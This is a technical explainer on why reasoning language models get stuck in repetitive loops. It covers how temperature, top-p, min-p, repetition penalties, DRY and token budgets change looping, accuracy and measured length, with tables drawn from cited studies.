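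At that temperature, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 nodes, 2.74 times the perfect learner's average of 24.6. When a perfect learner leaves the root for a branch, it picks the right one 71% of the time (0.5 out of 0.7). The trained model cannot tell the branches apart, so it should pick the right one 20% of the time. A walker with no memory that followed the trained model's probabilities would need about 87 nodes on average. The measured average is probably lower mainly because over a quarter of the walks failed, many by running out of budget, and the average includes only the nodes those walks visited before the budget ran out. If so, the error lengthens walks by more than the ratio of 2.74 suggests.

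When Pipis and colleagues shortened the branches to two steps, the same transformer learned which branch to choose, almost never looped and was nearly always right at every temperature. Here, raising the temperature made walks slightly longer, because the model sometimes sampled an unnecessary jump back to the start.

They also trained smaller transformers on the shorter graph. Under greedy decoding, a model with two layers instead of twelve returned from the root to the start about 10 times per walk, and a model with one layer did so about 53 times. The two-layer model's accuracy did not exceed 35.3% at any temperature up to 1. This fits the finding that smaller reasoning models loop more, and suggests that raising the temperature can do little to help a model too small to learn the hard step.

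### Small errors that persist

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to take one of the five branches uniformly at random, follow it to its end, and jump back to the start if the goal was not there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2.

The trained model came close, with errors of up to about 0.05 either way, but the errors persisted from one visit to the next. The most probable option stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, and the second most probable stayed the same on 60%. Greedy decoding never takes the second option, so the model was not just repeating its last choice. Under greedy decoding, a lead of a few hundredths was enough to send the model down the same wrong branch repeatedly. The most-visited branch received 11.84 visits per walk on average, and accuracy was 44.43%.

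At the positive temperatures tested, that count fell to about 2.1 and accuracy rose to about 99%. Length also returned to normal. At a temperature of 1, the model's walks averaged 29.56 nodes, compared with 29.92 for the teacher's.

Raising the temperature helps here because the learned probabilities are nearly right. With five equally likely branches, finding the goal takes five tries on average. If the probabilities were 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15 instead, it would take 5.13 tries, which is less than 3% more. Greedy decoding would choose the first branch every time because of its small lead, while sampling at a temperature of 1 would choose it only 25% of the time.

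Training can remove this second kind of loop directly. A model trained on walks slightly biased towards unvisited branches never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and always found the goal. Sampling at positive temperatures brought back some repeated visits.

### How far the graph task applies to real models

Each action in the graph is a single token, and it is clear whether it makes progress. A step in a real chain of thought may take hundreds of tokens and can be worded in many ways, and several causes of looping may act at once. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't mapped the graph onto real chains of thought. But they ran the GPT-5 progress test described earlier at three points in two looping responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B, at two temperatures. The table shows how many of 50 continuations moved the solution forward.

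| Point in the response | Student at 0.7 | Student at 1.0 | Teacher at 0.7 | Teacher at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem I-7, before the final loop | 1 | 8 | 34 | 32 |
| Problem I-5, at the first contradiction | 19 | 21 | 50 | 48 |
| Problem I-5, in the final loop | 10 | 27 | 34 | 42 |

The higher temperature helped the student at two of the three points and made little difference at the other, but the student remained behind the teacher at all three. These results are consistent with higher temperature reducing looping without changing the student's ability to find the next step. Three points from one student are suggestive evidence at most.

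The last row also shows that a model can get stuck in a loop by continuing another model's reasoning. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations from the first contradiction corrected the mistake and solved the problem. But all five from the later point, after thousands of words of the student's confused reasoning, got stuck in the same loop as the student.

A higher temperature may also fail to break a loop that reinforces itself, because the chance of sampling anything else soon becomes small. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the graph by replacing one in every thousand training walks with an endless loop. At a temperature of 0.2, in the version without exploration, the average number of returns from the root to the start rose from 6.16 to 33.52, and accuracy halved. A small amount of repetitive training text could therefore make loops in reasoning models much harder to escape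 at low temperatures.

### Does temperature help for any other reason?

Liquid AI questions a common justification for a higher temperature, that it lets a model explore more approaches. The company bases this on tests of two small models before and after it trained them to avoid loops. The looping rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of its own LFM2.5-2.6B and, under greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B.

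Before this training, LFM2.5-2.6B's benchmark scores rose with temperature as its looping rate fell. Afterwards, both models scored higher overall, did best near greedy decoding, and got worse as the temperature approached 1. Liquid AI suggests that the apparent benefit of exploration came mostly from avoiding loops. The model card for the finished *LFM2.5-2.6B* accordingly recommends a temperature of 0.1, although it also recommends a mild repetition penalty.

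The result is good evidence that loop avoidance accounts for much of the benefit in these two models. It fits the graph task, where a model without loops gained nothing from a higher temperature. But it doesn't show that exploration is useless, because the training may have provided some of the same benefit. It raises the probability of tokens that the model already ranked highly and that a higher temperature would sometimes have selected, so greedy decoding can select them after training. Even if the trained model no longer needs a higher temperature, the untrained model may still have needed it both to escape loops and to find better steps.

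Liquid AI also reports only overall scores, which mix the accuracy of finished responses with the share of responses that finish. To separate the two, a tester could run the untrained model on the same problems at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and at 0.6, with several responses per problem at 0.6, and sort the problems by whether the greedy response finished. If temperature helps only by preventing loops, accuracy should rise on the problems where the greedy response looped and stay level or fall on the rest. A clear rise on problems where the greedy response finished would mean that temperature also helps in some other way. No rise there would be weaker evidence against another effect, since those problems are mostly easier and leave less room to improve.

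A more direct test would decode greedily except where a loop starts. Whenever a detector found a loop, the software would return to the start of the loop, draw one different token and continue greedily. If this recovered most of the accuracy gained at temperature 0.6, avoiding loops would explain most of the benefit.

Forcing an answer when the budget runs out takes less compute but gives less information. *Beyond Sharpening* forced answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B before and after reinforcement learning. Without forced answers, accuracy was 1.0 to 5.5 points higher after training. With them, the difference was between −0.9 and +1.5 points, so most of the gain seems to have come from more responses reaching an answer within the budget. The same comparison between temperatures would show how many looping responses had already worked out the solution, but not what the others might have found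 if they had escaped the loop.

### The same training on larger models

*Jais 3* (2026) describes the same kind of training on six Arabic-centred models with up to 375 billion parameters. The developers trained each model on about 11,000 loops that it had produced itself at temperatures of 0.1 to 0.4. They stopped as soon as the alternatives outranked the loop-starting token about 35% of the time, because Liquid AI had found that longer training can damage a model and create new loops.

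They then used Liquid AI's detector to measure looping on 3,061 separate prompts. They generated one response per prompt at each of three temperatures (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), with a limit of 22,000 tokens. The table gives the average over the three temperatures. The last column shows the finished model, after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before loop training | After loop training | Finished model |
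|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B (4B active) | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B (23B active) | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Before the training, the 7B model's looping rate fell as temperature rose, from 18.8% of responses at 0.1 to 7.7% at 0.6. Afterwards, its rate was between 1.1% and 1.9% at all three temperatures and rose slightly with temperature. All six models showed this reversal from falling to rising rates. Sampling similarly brought back some repeated visits in the graph task.

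*Jais 3* therefore supports half of Liquid AI's argument, that a higher temperature no longer reduces loops once training has removed most of them. The paper doesn't give accuracy by temperature for the loop-trained models, so it can't show whether they would also score best near greedy decoding. The 7B model gained about two points on the Arabic benchmarks, which is compatible with either possibility.

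The developers still recommend a temperature of 0.7 for Arabic and 1.0 for English, far above Liquid AI's 0.1. The reinforcement learning stage sampled responses at 1.0, and a model may work best near the temperature it was trained with, so the recommendation may have little to do with exploration.

### When temperature is not enough

Alimaskina and colleagues compared two temperatures on their 2-bit models. They probably used MATH-500, since the scores at temperature 0.6 match the models' results on that benchmark.

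| Model and temperature | Accuracy | Looping rate | Hit-limit rate | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B at 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B at 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B at 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B at 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

The higher temperature clearly reduced looping in Qwen3-32B. The 4.4-point gain in accuracy is less certain, because each figure comes from a single run on 500 problems, and the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Qwen3-8B looped in at least 90% of responses at either temperature and answered correctly about one time in six. Compression had probably damaged it too badly for the change in temperature to matter.

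At a temperature of 0.6, the share of Qwen3-32B's responses that finished before the limit rose by 13 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 4.4 points. If no cut-off responses were scored as correct, accuracy among finished responses fell from 82% to 75%. As in the invented example earlier, this drop could mean that the model finished responses to harder problems or that its reasoning got worse.

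At the higher temperature, the mean length fell by almost 3,000 tokens because fewer responses ran to the limit. But if cut-off responses averaged about 30,000 tokens of reasoning, finished responses grew from roughly 3,200 tokens to 3,900. A tester who looked only at the mean would conclude that the model had become more concise.

### Choosing temperatures and plotting the results

A temperature sweep should include 0, the model's recommended temperature and at least one higher setting. Pipis and colleagues used six evenly spaced settings that cover the range providers usually recommend, so the same settings suit most models. For a model with a default of 1.0, adding 1.2 shows whether accuracy is already falling at that temperature.

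If there is only enough computing time for four temperatures, 0, 0.3, the default and 1.0 are a reasonable choice (with 1.2 as the fourth if the default is 1.0). The 0.3 setting is worth keeping because looping can change fastest at low temperatures. In the worked example above, the probability of the easy action drops from 0.90 to 0.48 between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5, then only to 0.30 by 1.0. A sweep that jumps from 0 to 0.6 would miss most of the drop.

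The problems, token budget and detector must be the same at every temperature. Top-p and any penalties must also stay fixed, because changing them can cancel or imitate the effect of temperature. A tester who uses the sweep to pick the best temperature should measure that setting again on new problems, because the highest of six noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

The results are easiest to read as three panels, one above the other, with temperature along the bottom of each:

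- The top panel plots the looping rate and the hit-limit rate. A gap that opens between them points to long reasoning or semantic loops that the detector misses.
- The middle panel plots the shares of correct, wrong and unfinished responses, which add up to 100%. This shows whether responses that stop looping become right answers or wrong ones.
- The bottom panel plots the median length of finished responses and the mean length of all responses. The mean alone would mostly follow the loops.

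Separate panels are better than one chart with two vertical scales, where the choice of scales determines where the lines cross. Error bars should again come from resampling whole problems. If the model has a teacher or there is a larger model from the same family, that model's results should appear in the same panels, because only a comparison shows whether responses are still longer than necessary.

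## Top-p and repetition penalties: when a loop can end

Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to leave a loop by chance. The truncation rule, such as top-p, and any repetition penalty can remove or restore that chance.

### Why a running loop is hard to leave

Repeating a sentence makes a model more likely to repeat it again. *Learning to Break the Loop* measured this by filling a model's input with up to 100 copies of one sentence and recording the probability of each token in every copy. Over 90% of tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first, and the probabilities kept rising until they reached a ceiling. The effect occurred even with strings of random words, but it was stronger for sentences that had a higher initial probability, the kind that greedy decoding produces.

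Chen and Wang extended the measurement to eleven newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and to 200 copies. By the end, the typical odds in favour of continuing the loop at a given token ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

Pipis and colleagues produced the same rise in the graph task by adding endless loops to the training walks. During a loop, the model's probability of jumping back to the start climbed towards 1, but it stayed roughly constant in a model trained without endless loops.

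### The chance that a loop survives

As long as a model stays in a loop, the text it will write is known in advance. A tester can therefore write out the loop, run the model over it once (a forward pass), and read off the probability of continuing at every token. Chen and Wang multiply these probabilities to find the chance that the loop survives. If the repeated unit has $L$ tokens and $q_{n,l}$ is the probability of its $l$-th token after $n$ complete copies, the chance of completing one more copy is

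$$Q_n = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_{n,l}$$

With $k$ copies already written, the chance of at least $m$ more is $Q_k \times Q_{k+1} \times \dots \times Q_{k+m-1}$. The probabilities must be taken after the sampler has applied all its rules. In one check, the formula gave a survival chance of 0.786, and sampling gave 0.789.

If $Q$ is the same for every copy, the loop lasts for $Q/(1-Q)$ more copies on average. The table applies this to a 20-token unit under plain sampling, which draws from the full distribution. The last column gives the chance that the loop lasts long enough to be counted under the 30-gram rule described earlier, which takes 410 tokens, including the 20 in the original copy.

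| Probability of continuing, per token | Chance of one more copy | Average further copies | Chance that the 30-gram rule counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 4.5 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 98% | about 50 | 68% |

A looping rate therefore depends on both how often loops begin and how easily they end, so two models that enter loops equally often could still have very different looping rates.

With top-p set to 0.95, neither loop in the table can end as long as its probabilities stay the same. At every position, the token that continues the loop has a probability above 0.95, so top-p discards all the alternatives and the probability of continuing becomes 1. Chen and Wang call such a position "locked".

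### When a position locks

Min-p, another truncation rule, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. In the conditions below, $q$ is the probability of the token that continues the loop.

| Sampling rule | The position locks when |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | never |
| Top-p with threshold $\pi$ above 0.5 | $q$ is at least $\pi$ |
| Min-p with fraction $\beta$ | the runner-up's probability is below $\beta q$ |
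| Greedy decoding | $q$ is above the runner-up's probability |

Min-p can force a loop to continue at a position where top-p would let it end. Suppose $q$ is 0.90 and ten other tokens each have probability 0.01. Top-p at 0.95 keeps some of the ten, but min-p at 0.05 removes every token below 0.045, which leaves only the token that continues the loop.

A loop can end if even one position is unlocked, though it may take a while. Suppose 19 of the 20 tokens in a unit are locked under top-p 0.95, and at the remaining position the loop token has a probability of 0.94 and the runner-up 0.03. Top-p keeps both tokens, so the model has about a 1 in 32 chance of leaving the loop on each pass.

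Chen and Wang tested 150 repeated passages on each of their models. Under top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages had every position locked throughout the last ten copies measured, compared with none under plain sampling.

But a loop can use up the token budget without locking. The researchers also had models write structured output, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 360 responses per setting. With the makers' recommended settings, 59 of Qwen3-4B's responses and 54 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped until the limit. With the same temperature of 0.6 but no truncation, the counts were 53 and 40, and neither drop is clearly larger than chance. With no truncation and a temperature of 1, they fell to 24 and 0, so temperature seems to have mattered more than truncation here.

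The survival formula helps explain why. If the loop token has a probability of 0.99 and only one alternative, a temperature of 0.6 raises that probability to about 0.9995. The 20-token loop then lasts for about 105 more copies instead of 4.5, which takes up 2,100 tokens, most of the budget in this test.

### The order of operations

Temperature can also change when a position locks, but only if the software applies it before truncation. In that order, top-p is certain to lock a position if

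$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \ge t \,\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $t$ is the temperature, at most 1. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, the threshold for $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.823, because the lower temperature raises 0.823 to 0.9 before top-p is applied. This threshold is sufficient but not necessary. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens, a position can lock at an even lower $q$.

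If truncation comes first, the threshold stays at 0.9 whatever the temperature. Popular programs differ on this point:

- Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, applies temperature before truncation.
- llama.cpp, a program often used to run models on personal computers, does the reverse. *Sampling args in llama-server* gives its default order as penalties first, then truncation rules including top-k, top-p and min-p, and temperature last.
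- vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, applies penalties before its sampling step.
- mistral.rs puts penalties last, after temperature and truncation, according to its documentation page *Sampling parameters*. If the program follows that order, no penalty can free a locked position, because truncation has already removed every alternative.

Two testers could therefore both report "temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95", the defaults for DeepSeek's R1, yet use different samplers. In Transformers, a position would lock once $q$ reached about 0.854. In llama.cpp, it would lock at 0.95, or slightly lower if top-k had already removed some alternatives.

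In the forward-pass tests, applying a temperature of 0.7 first made loops lock earlier in all eleven models. But Chen and Wang generated ordinary responses only with llama.cpp, so it is unclear how much the order changes the looping rate.

### Bounded and growing penalties

A penalty lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each of these scores, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for every earlier use of the token.

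Whether a penalty can end a loop depends largely on whether the penalty keeps growing. Under top-p 0.9, a lock is guaranteed once the loop token's probability reaches 0.9. Subtracting 1 from the token's score raises that threshold to 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to 0.9945. Self-reinforcement often pushes the token's probability past these thresholds, so a bounded penalty may only delay the lock. A penalty that grows with every copy eventually exceeds the loop's score advantage, provided that some probability remains on tokens the model has not yet used.

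The look-back window, the stretch of recent text in which the software counts a token's earlier uses, can limit how large a penalty grows. The default window in llama.cpp is 64 tokens. In a loop that repeats every 20 tokens, a token that occurs once per copy has only three earlier uses in that window, so a frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts at most 1.5. If the window covered the full text, the penalty would subtract 15 after 30 copies.

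In ten of the eleven models, a frequency penalty of 0.5 left 56% to 99% of the test passages locked at the end when its window was 64 tokens, and none when its window was the full text.

Growing penalties also have drawbacks. With a frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's structured responses that looped to the limit fell from 54 to 7. But responses containing any loop rose from 58 to 85, and the average share of requested items it produced fell from 66% to 43%.

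### One repetition penalty, different effects

The setting usually named "repetition penalty" divides the score of an already used token by a number such as 1.1 if the score is positive, and multiplies the score by that number if it is negative. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, shows that the effect depends on where a model's scores lie relative to zero. That position has no meaning, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

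Suppose the loop token scores 10 and an unused alternative scores 8. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the loop token's score to 7.7, below the alternative's. If every score were 9 points lower, the two tokens would score 1 and −1, and their probabilities before the penalty would be the same. But the penalty would lower the loop token's score only to 0.77, which is still above the alternative's, so the loop would continue.

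Among five models that Hollows measured, the share of used tokens with positive scores ranged from 17% to 95%. The same penalty therefore affects each model differently, so using the same value for two models does not make a comparison fair.

Strong penalties also damage text that has to repeat. Hollows asked a 7-billion-parameter coding model for output in JSON, a data format that repeats quotation marks, commas and brackets, for 200 real-world specifications. The share of valid outputs fell from 97% without a penalty to 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. With llama.cpp's 64-token window, it was 12% at 1.3, probably because the window concentrates the penalty on recent punctuation.

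### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes the token that would extend a match between the end of the text and an earlier passage. For a match of $M$ tokens, it subtracts

$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,M-2}$$

with the usual settings, as long as $M$ is at least 2. A match of 5 tokens costs 4.3 points and a match of 10 costs 70, so long repeats soon become all but impossible.

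DRY never penalizes tokens that contain newlines, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, and its matches cannot extend across them. These tokens, called sequence breakers, let formatting such as speaker labels and list markers recur. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Repeat Yourself* that DRY wrongly penalized formatting more than 23 times as often when the sequence breakers were switched off.

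The main test covered three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Without DRY, 12.4% of tokens extended a run of at least four tokens that had already appeared, compared with 6.5% with DRY. A control that disturbed the scores equally often, but without checking for matches, left the figure at 12.1%, so the reduction must come from the matching. But this measure counts every short reuse of earlier text, including harmless ones, so a drop of nearly half does not mean that half as many responses loop.

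Chen and Wang found that the breakers also help some loops persist, because they cap the penalty. If a loop's longest stretch without a breaker has $g$ tokens, a match can never exceed $g-1$ tokens. To test this, they inserted a colon after every $g$ tokens in repeated sentences. The table covers the passages that locked under top-p 0.9 without DRY.

| Tokens between colons ($g$) | Largest DRY penalty | Still locked with DRY |
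|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.2% |

When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 passages. The breakers are therefore clearly responsible.

The same pattern appeared in ordinary generation. Across four sets of runs with 1,780 responses per setting, the default samplers produced 233 loops, 123 of which had a stretch of at least eight tokens between breakers or no breaker at all. DRY can penalize loops of that kind heavily, and none occurred when it was used. The number of other loops barely changed, from 110 to 109. JSON records, short lines and quoted dialogue contain many breakers, so DRY is weakest on the kinds of output where these models looped most.

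### Closing the blind spot

The researchers' remedy is a penalty based on how often the last 24 tokens have already occurred with the same next token after them, ignoring breakers. From the second occurrence on, the penalty triples each time, from 0.8 to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6. They tested it both together with DRY, a combination they call DRY-C, and in place of DRY's length-based penalty.

Five models each answered 24 structured prompts 15 times, giving 1,800 responses per sampler. The last column shows the share of requested items produced, averaged across the five models.

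| Sampler | Responses with a loop | Loops that reached the limit | Requested items produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 | 43% |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 50% |
| DRY-C | 34 | 0 | 49% |
| Count penalty alone | 92 | 1 | 46% |

DRY-C cut the number of loops from 167 with DRY to 34, and none ran to the limit. But the models produced no more of the requested items than they did with DRY, so the looping rate alone would be a misleading measure of improvement.

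The evidence is also limited because the 1,800 responses come from only 24 prompts. In the earlier four sets of runs, three prompts accounted for 62 of the 109 loops that remained under DRY.

### What DRY costs in accuracy

DRY lowered accuracy on both sets of mathematics problems, while the count penalty alone made no clear difference. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Default accuracy | Change with DRY | Change with the count penalty alone |
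|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

Mathematical working has to reuse expressions, and DRY starts to penalize a reused expression by its third token. On one problem, Qwen3-4B derived (a+5)(b+2) and then gave its answer as (a+5)(a+2). Of the 85 MATH-500 problems that this model got wrong only with DRY, 58 hit the limit of 8,192 tokens, so DRY apparently caused cut-offs even though it is meant to prevent loops. DRY-C scored about the same as DRY, since it keeps the length-based penalty.

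Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss on GSM8K with Llama-3-70B, which scored 92.1% without DRY and 92.0% with it. They used a much larger model, easier problems than MATH-500 and a look-back window of 1,024 tokens instead of the 4,096 that Chen and Wang used elsewhere. The window explains only part of the difference. Shortening it to 1,024 tokens raised Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 score by 5 points but left it 9.2 points below the default, and it made no clear difference to Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3-70B's scores also stayed about the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which grades conversations. DRY may well be harmless on large models, but all three results come from one model that does not write long chains of thought.

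### More loops, but more finished responses

A repetition penalty can also raise the looping rate and still help. Lazaridis and colleagues tested a penalty of 1.15 on a version of Gemma 4 26B that they had edited to loop less. When they asked the model to list the episodes of *The Wire*, the penalty raised the number of runs with exact loops from two to seven out of eight.

However, across the three prompts used for long runs, the number of responses that ended on their own rose from 3 to 15 of 24 with a budget of about 4,000 tokens, and from 6 to 17 of 24 with about 8,000. The next table combines the two budgets, for 48 responses per row, and adds the unedited Gemma 4 31B. "Loops" includes collapsed lists.

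| Model | Penalty | Loops | Cut off without a detected loop | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, edited | none | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, edited | 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, unedited | none | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, unedited | 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |

Without the penalty, the edited 26B model mostly kept correcting itself in different words until the budget ran out. The penalty nearly eliminated these cut-offs, which a loop detector does not count. In the 31B model, the penalty halved the number of loops, but most of the responses that no longer looped seem to have turned into endless self-correction, and only two more finished. A tester who compared only looping rates would therefore favor the penalty for the 31B model, even though it helped the 26B model more. The finished responses may still list incorrect titles.

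Penalties can also cause failures that don't look like loops. The same researchers asked the small Gemma 4 E4B for a long Rust program 30 times at each penalty setting. At penalties of 1 (no effect) and 1.15, every response passed their check. At 1.3, 22 responses hit the limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented or invalid code, such as "writable!" instead of the real command "writeln!". A strict check for periodic loops caught only one of the 22. The larger 31B model was unaffected at all three settings.

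### Reporting and testing penalties

Anyone who publishes a looping rate should report top-p, min-p, top-k and every penalty, with its look-back window and any sequence breakers, and the order in which the software applies them. A penalty can be active even if the user never sets it. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default.

A penalty setting can also fail without an error message. According to llama.cpp's documentation, a look-back window of −1 covers the whole context, but Hollows found that it disabled the penalty in the version tested. A tester can check for this by running the same prompt with greedy decoding, once without a penalty and once with a very strong one. If the text does not change, the penalty is probably not working.

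A penalty can also hide repetition from the detector, because both respond to exact matches. When Chen and Wang asked models to copy a fixed note into every record, DRY led them to add extra spaces to later copies, which broke the match. Responses with no exact loop but mostly near-identical lines were slightly more common with DRY-C than with DRY, although repetition fell overall. Testers should therefore repeat the hand check of their detector after adding a penalty.

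A penalty should not be judged by its looping rate alone. A fair test runs the same problems with and without the penalty and compares looping rate, accuracy and the share of responses that finish. It should also include tasks that require repetition, such as code, JSON and copying. DRY, for example, cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10% when users asked for a passage to be repeated word for word.

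## How the token budget changes what is measured

A loop that the sampler does not end continues until the output reaches the token budget. The budget therefore limits how much of the loop is available for detection, and it also affects accuracy and reasoning length.

### What a cap does to each measure

If a loop begins at token 25,000 and repeats a 300-token unit, the 30-gram rule of Pipis and colleagues needs 25,000 + 19 × 300 + 30 = 30,730 tokens to flag it, by the detection formula given earlier. The response therefore counts as looping with a budget of 32,000 tokens, but with a budget of 30,000 it counts only as cut off, although it already contains more than 16 copies of the unit.

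A cap also limits the recorded length. If a response would naturally end after $T$ tokens and the budget is $B$, the tester records whichever is smaller. The mean recorded length is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{B-1} S(t)$$

where $S(t)$ is the share of responses that would run past token $t$. The mean keeps growing with the budget as long as any response is still running. If 10% of responses loop forever, every extra 10,000 tokens of budget adds at least 1,000 tokens to the mean. The median stays the same once more than half of the responses finish.

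The effect on accuracy can be even larger, because most graders mark an unfinished response wrong. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and changed only the token cap. At 256 tokens, the model scored 51.6% and hit the cap on 59.2% of the problems. At 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2% and hit the cap on 0.2%. Raising the cap to 4,096 left accuracy unchanged and added about three tokens to the mean length of 290. In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode on and a 256-token cap, every response used up the budget on reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%.

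These effects appear at different budgets, as the next table shows with four invented responses. The first reaches the right answer at token 8,000 and the second at token 24,000. The third is the loop described above, and the fourth starts repeating a 50-token unit at token 6,000.

| Budget | Accuracy | Looping rate | Hit-limit rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 25% | 75% | 9,500 |
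| 20,000 | 25% | 25% | 75% | 17,000 |
| 30,000 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 23,000 |
| 40,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 28,000 |

The model is the same in every row; only the token budget differs. Raising the budget from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens changes only the mean length. Accuracy doubles at 30,000, when the second response has enough tokens to finish, and the looping rate doubles at 40,000, when the third loop has repeated enough times to be counted.

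At a small token budget, it can be impossible to tell whether a model is looping or just needs more tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) describes a distilled model that finished 22 of 50 MATH-500 responses in under 750 tokens, while 11 hit the limit of 4,096. The paper's conclusion that no bounded budget suits this model goes too far, because 4,096 was the largest budget tested and reasoning models often need more. The 11 responses could be loops, slow solutions or a mixture.

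A cap also lowers the mean length without making the reasoning more concise. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that cutting a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's budget from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. At the smaller budget, 93.3% of responses reached the cap. Two versions of the model trained for shorter reasoning used about as many tokens as the capped model but scored 61.0% and 62.3%.

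### When extra budget only adds text

Alimaskina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, at full precision and with 2-bit weights, under limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The full-precision model's accuracy rose with the limit, reaching 66.2% at 32,000 tokens. The 2-bit model's reasoning grew much longer, but its accuracy stayed almost flat, ending at 42.9%.

The commit gap is the fraction of the reasoning that comes after the first readable answer. As the token budget grew, the gap fell at full precision and rose sharply at 2 bits. The gap always rises with the budget if a response gives an answer but never stops. If the answer first appears at token 3,000, for example, the gap is 25% with a budget of 4,000 tokens, 63% with 8,000 and 91% with 32,000. If a response ends on its own, the gap stays the same once the budget is large enough for it to finish. The rise at 2 bits therefore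 suggests that the model often wrote down an answer and then failed to stop.

The test covers one model and 198 questions, with a single run per setting, so true accuracy could have changed by several points even though measured accuracy stayed flat. The comparison with full precision is still informative because both versions answered the same questions under the same token limits.

Short budgets can also make compressed models look faster than they are. The 2-bit Qwen3-32B generates tokens about three times as fast as the full-precision model when it handles one request at a time, so it saves time unless it writes more than three times as many tokens. Under a 4,000-token cap, it can write that many only if the full-precision model averages less than about 1,300. A 32,000-token cap allows much longer outputs, which can cancel the saving. At that budget, the 2-bit models' overall speed was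 only 0.23 times that of full precision across the eight model-benchmark pairs with unstable reasoning, a group that includes Qwen3-32B. Alimaskina and colleagues note that several recent studies of faster reasoning stop at around 8,000 tokens.

A fix for looping can also look more complete at a short token budget than at a longer one. Lazaridis and colleagues used a 1,536-token limit when choosing their edits to the Gemma models. At that limit, the edit to the 31B model reduced loops from 13 to 0 in 64 runs with reasoning on. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the edits still worked in the two smaller models, but the two larger ones often got stuck in the endless self-correction described earlier.

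### A measured saving depends on the budget

The budget can also hide a real difference in reasoning length. Some layers in Qwen3.5 models keep a running memory of earlier text. In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, Mia and Amini (2026) edited the models to double the rate at which this memory fades, and the models then reasoned more briefly. The researchers generated one new response per question at every budget.

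The table shows results on MATH-Dev, a set of 200 competition problems, for the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The "Unfinished" column is for the unedited model. The other columns give the edit's effect on mean reasoning length, in percent, and on accuracy, in percentage points.

| Budget | 2B unfinished | 2B length | 2B accuracy | 9B unfinished | 9B length | 9B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
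| 4,096 | 92.5% | +0.4% | +0.5 | 68.5% | −3.1% | +4.0 |
| 8,192 | 81.5% | +0.9% | +0.5 | 38.5% | −7.2% | +9.0 |
| 16,384 | 62.5% | −1.6% | +6.0 | 15.0% | −11.1% | +9.5 |
| 34,000 | 32.0% | −13.7% | +9.5 | 3.0% | −22.6% | +1.0 |
| 81,920 | 14.0% | −22.3% | −0.5 | 0.5% | −21.1% | −0.5 |

With a budget of 81,920 tokens, the edit shortens the 2B model's reasoning by 22.3%, but with a budget of 16,384 it appears to make little difference. The smaller budget understates the saving because responses that hit the limit are all recorded as the same length. For example, if the edit shortens a response from 20,000 tokens to 15,000, the true saving is 25%, but the measured saving is 8% with a budget of 16,384 and zero with a budget of 10,000.

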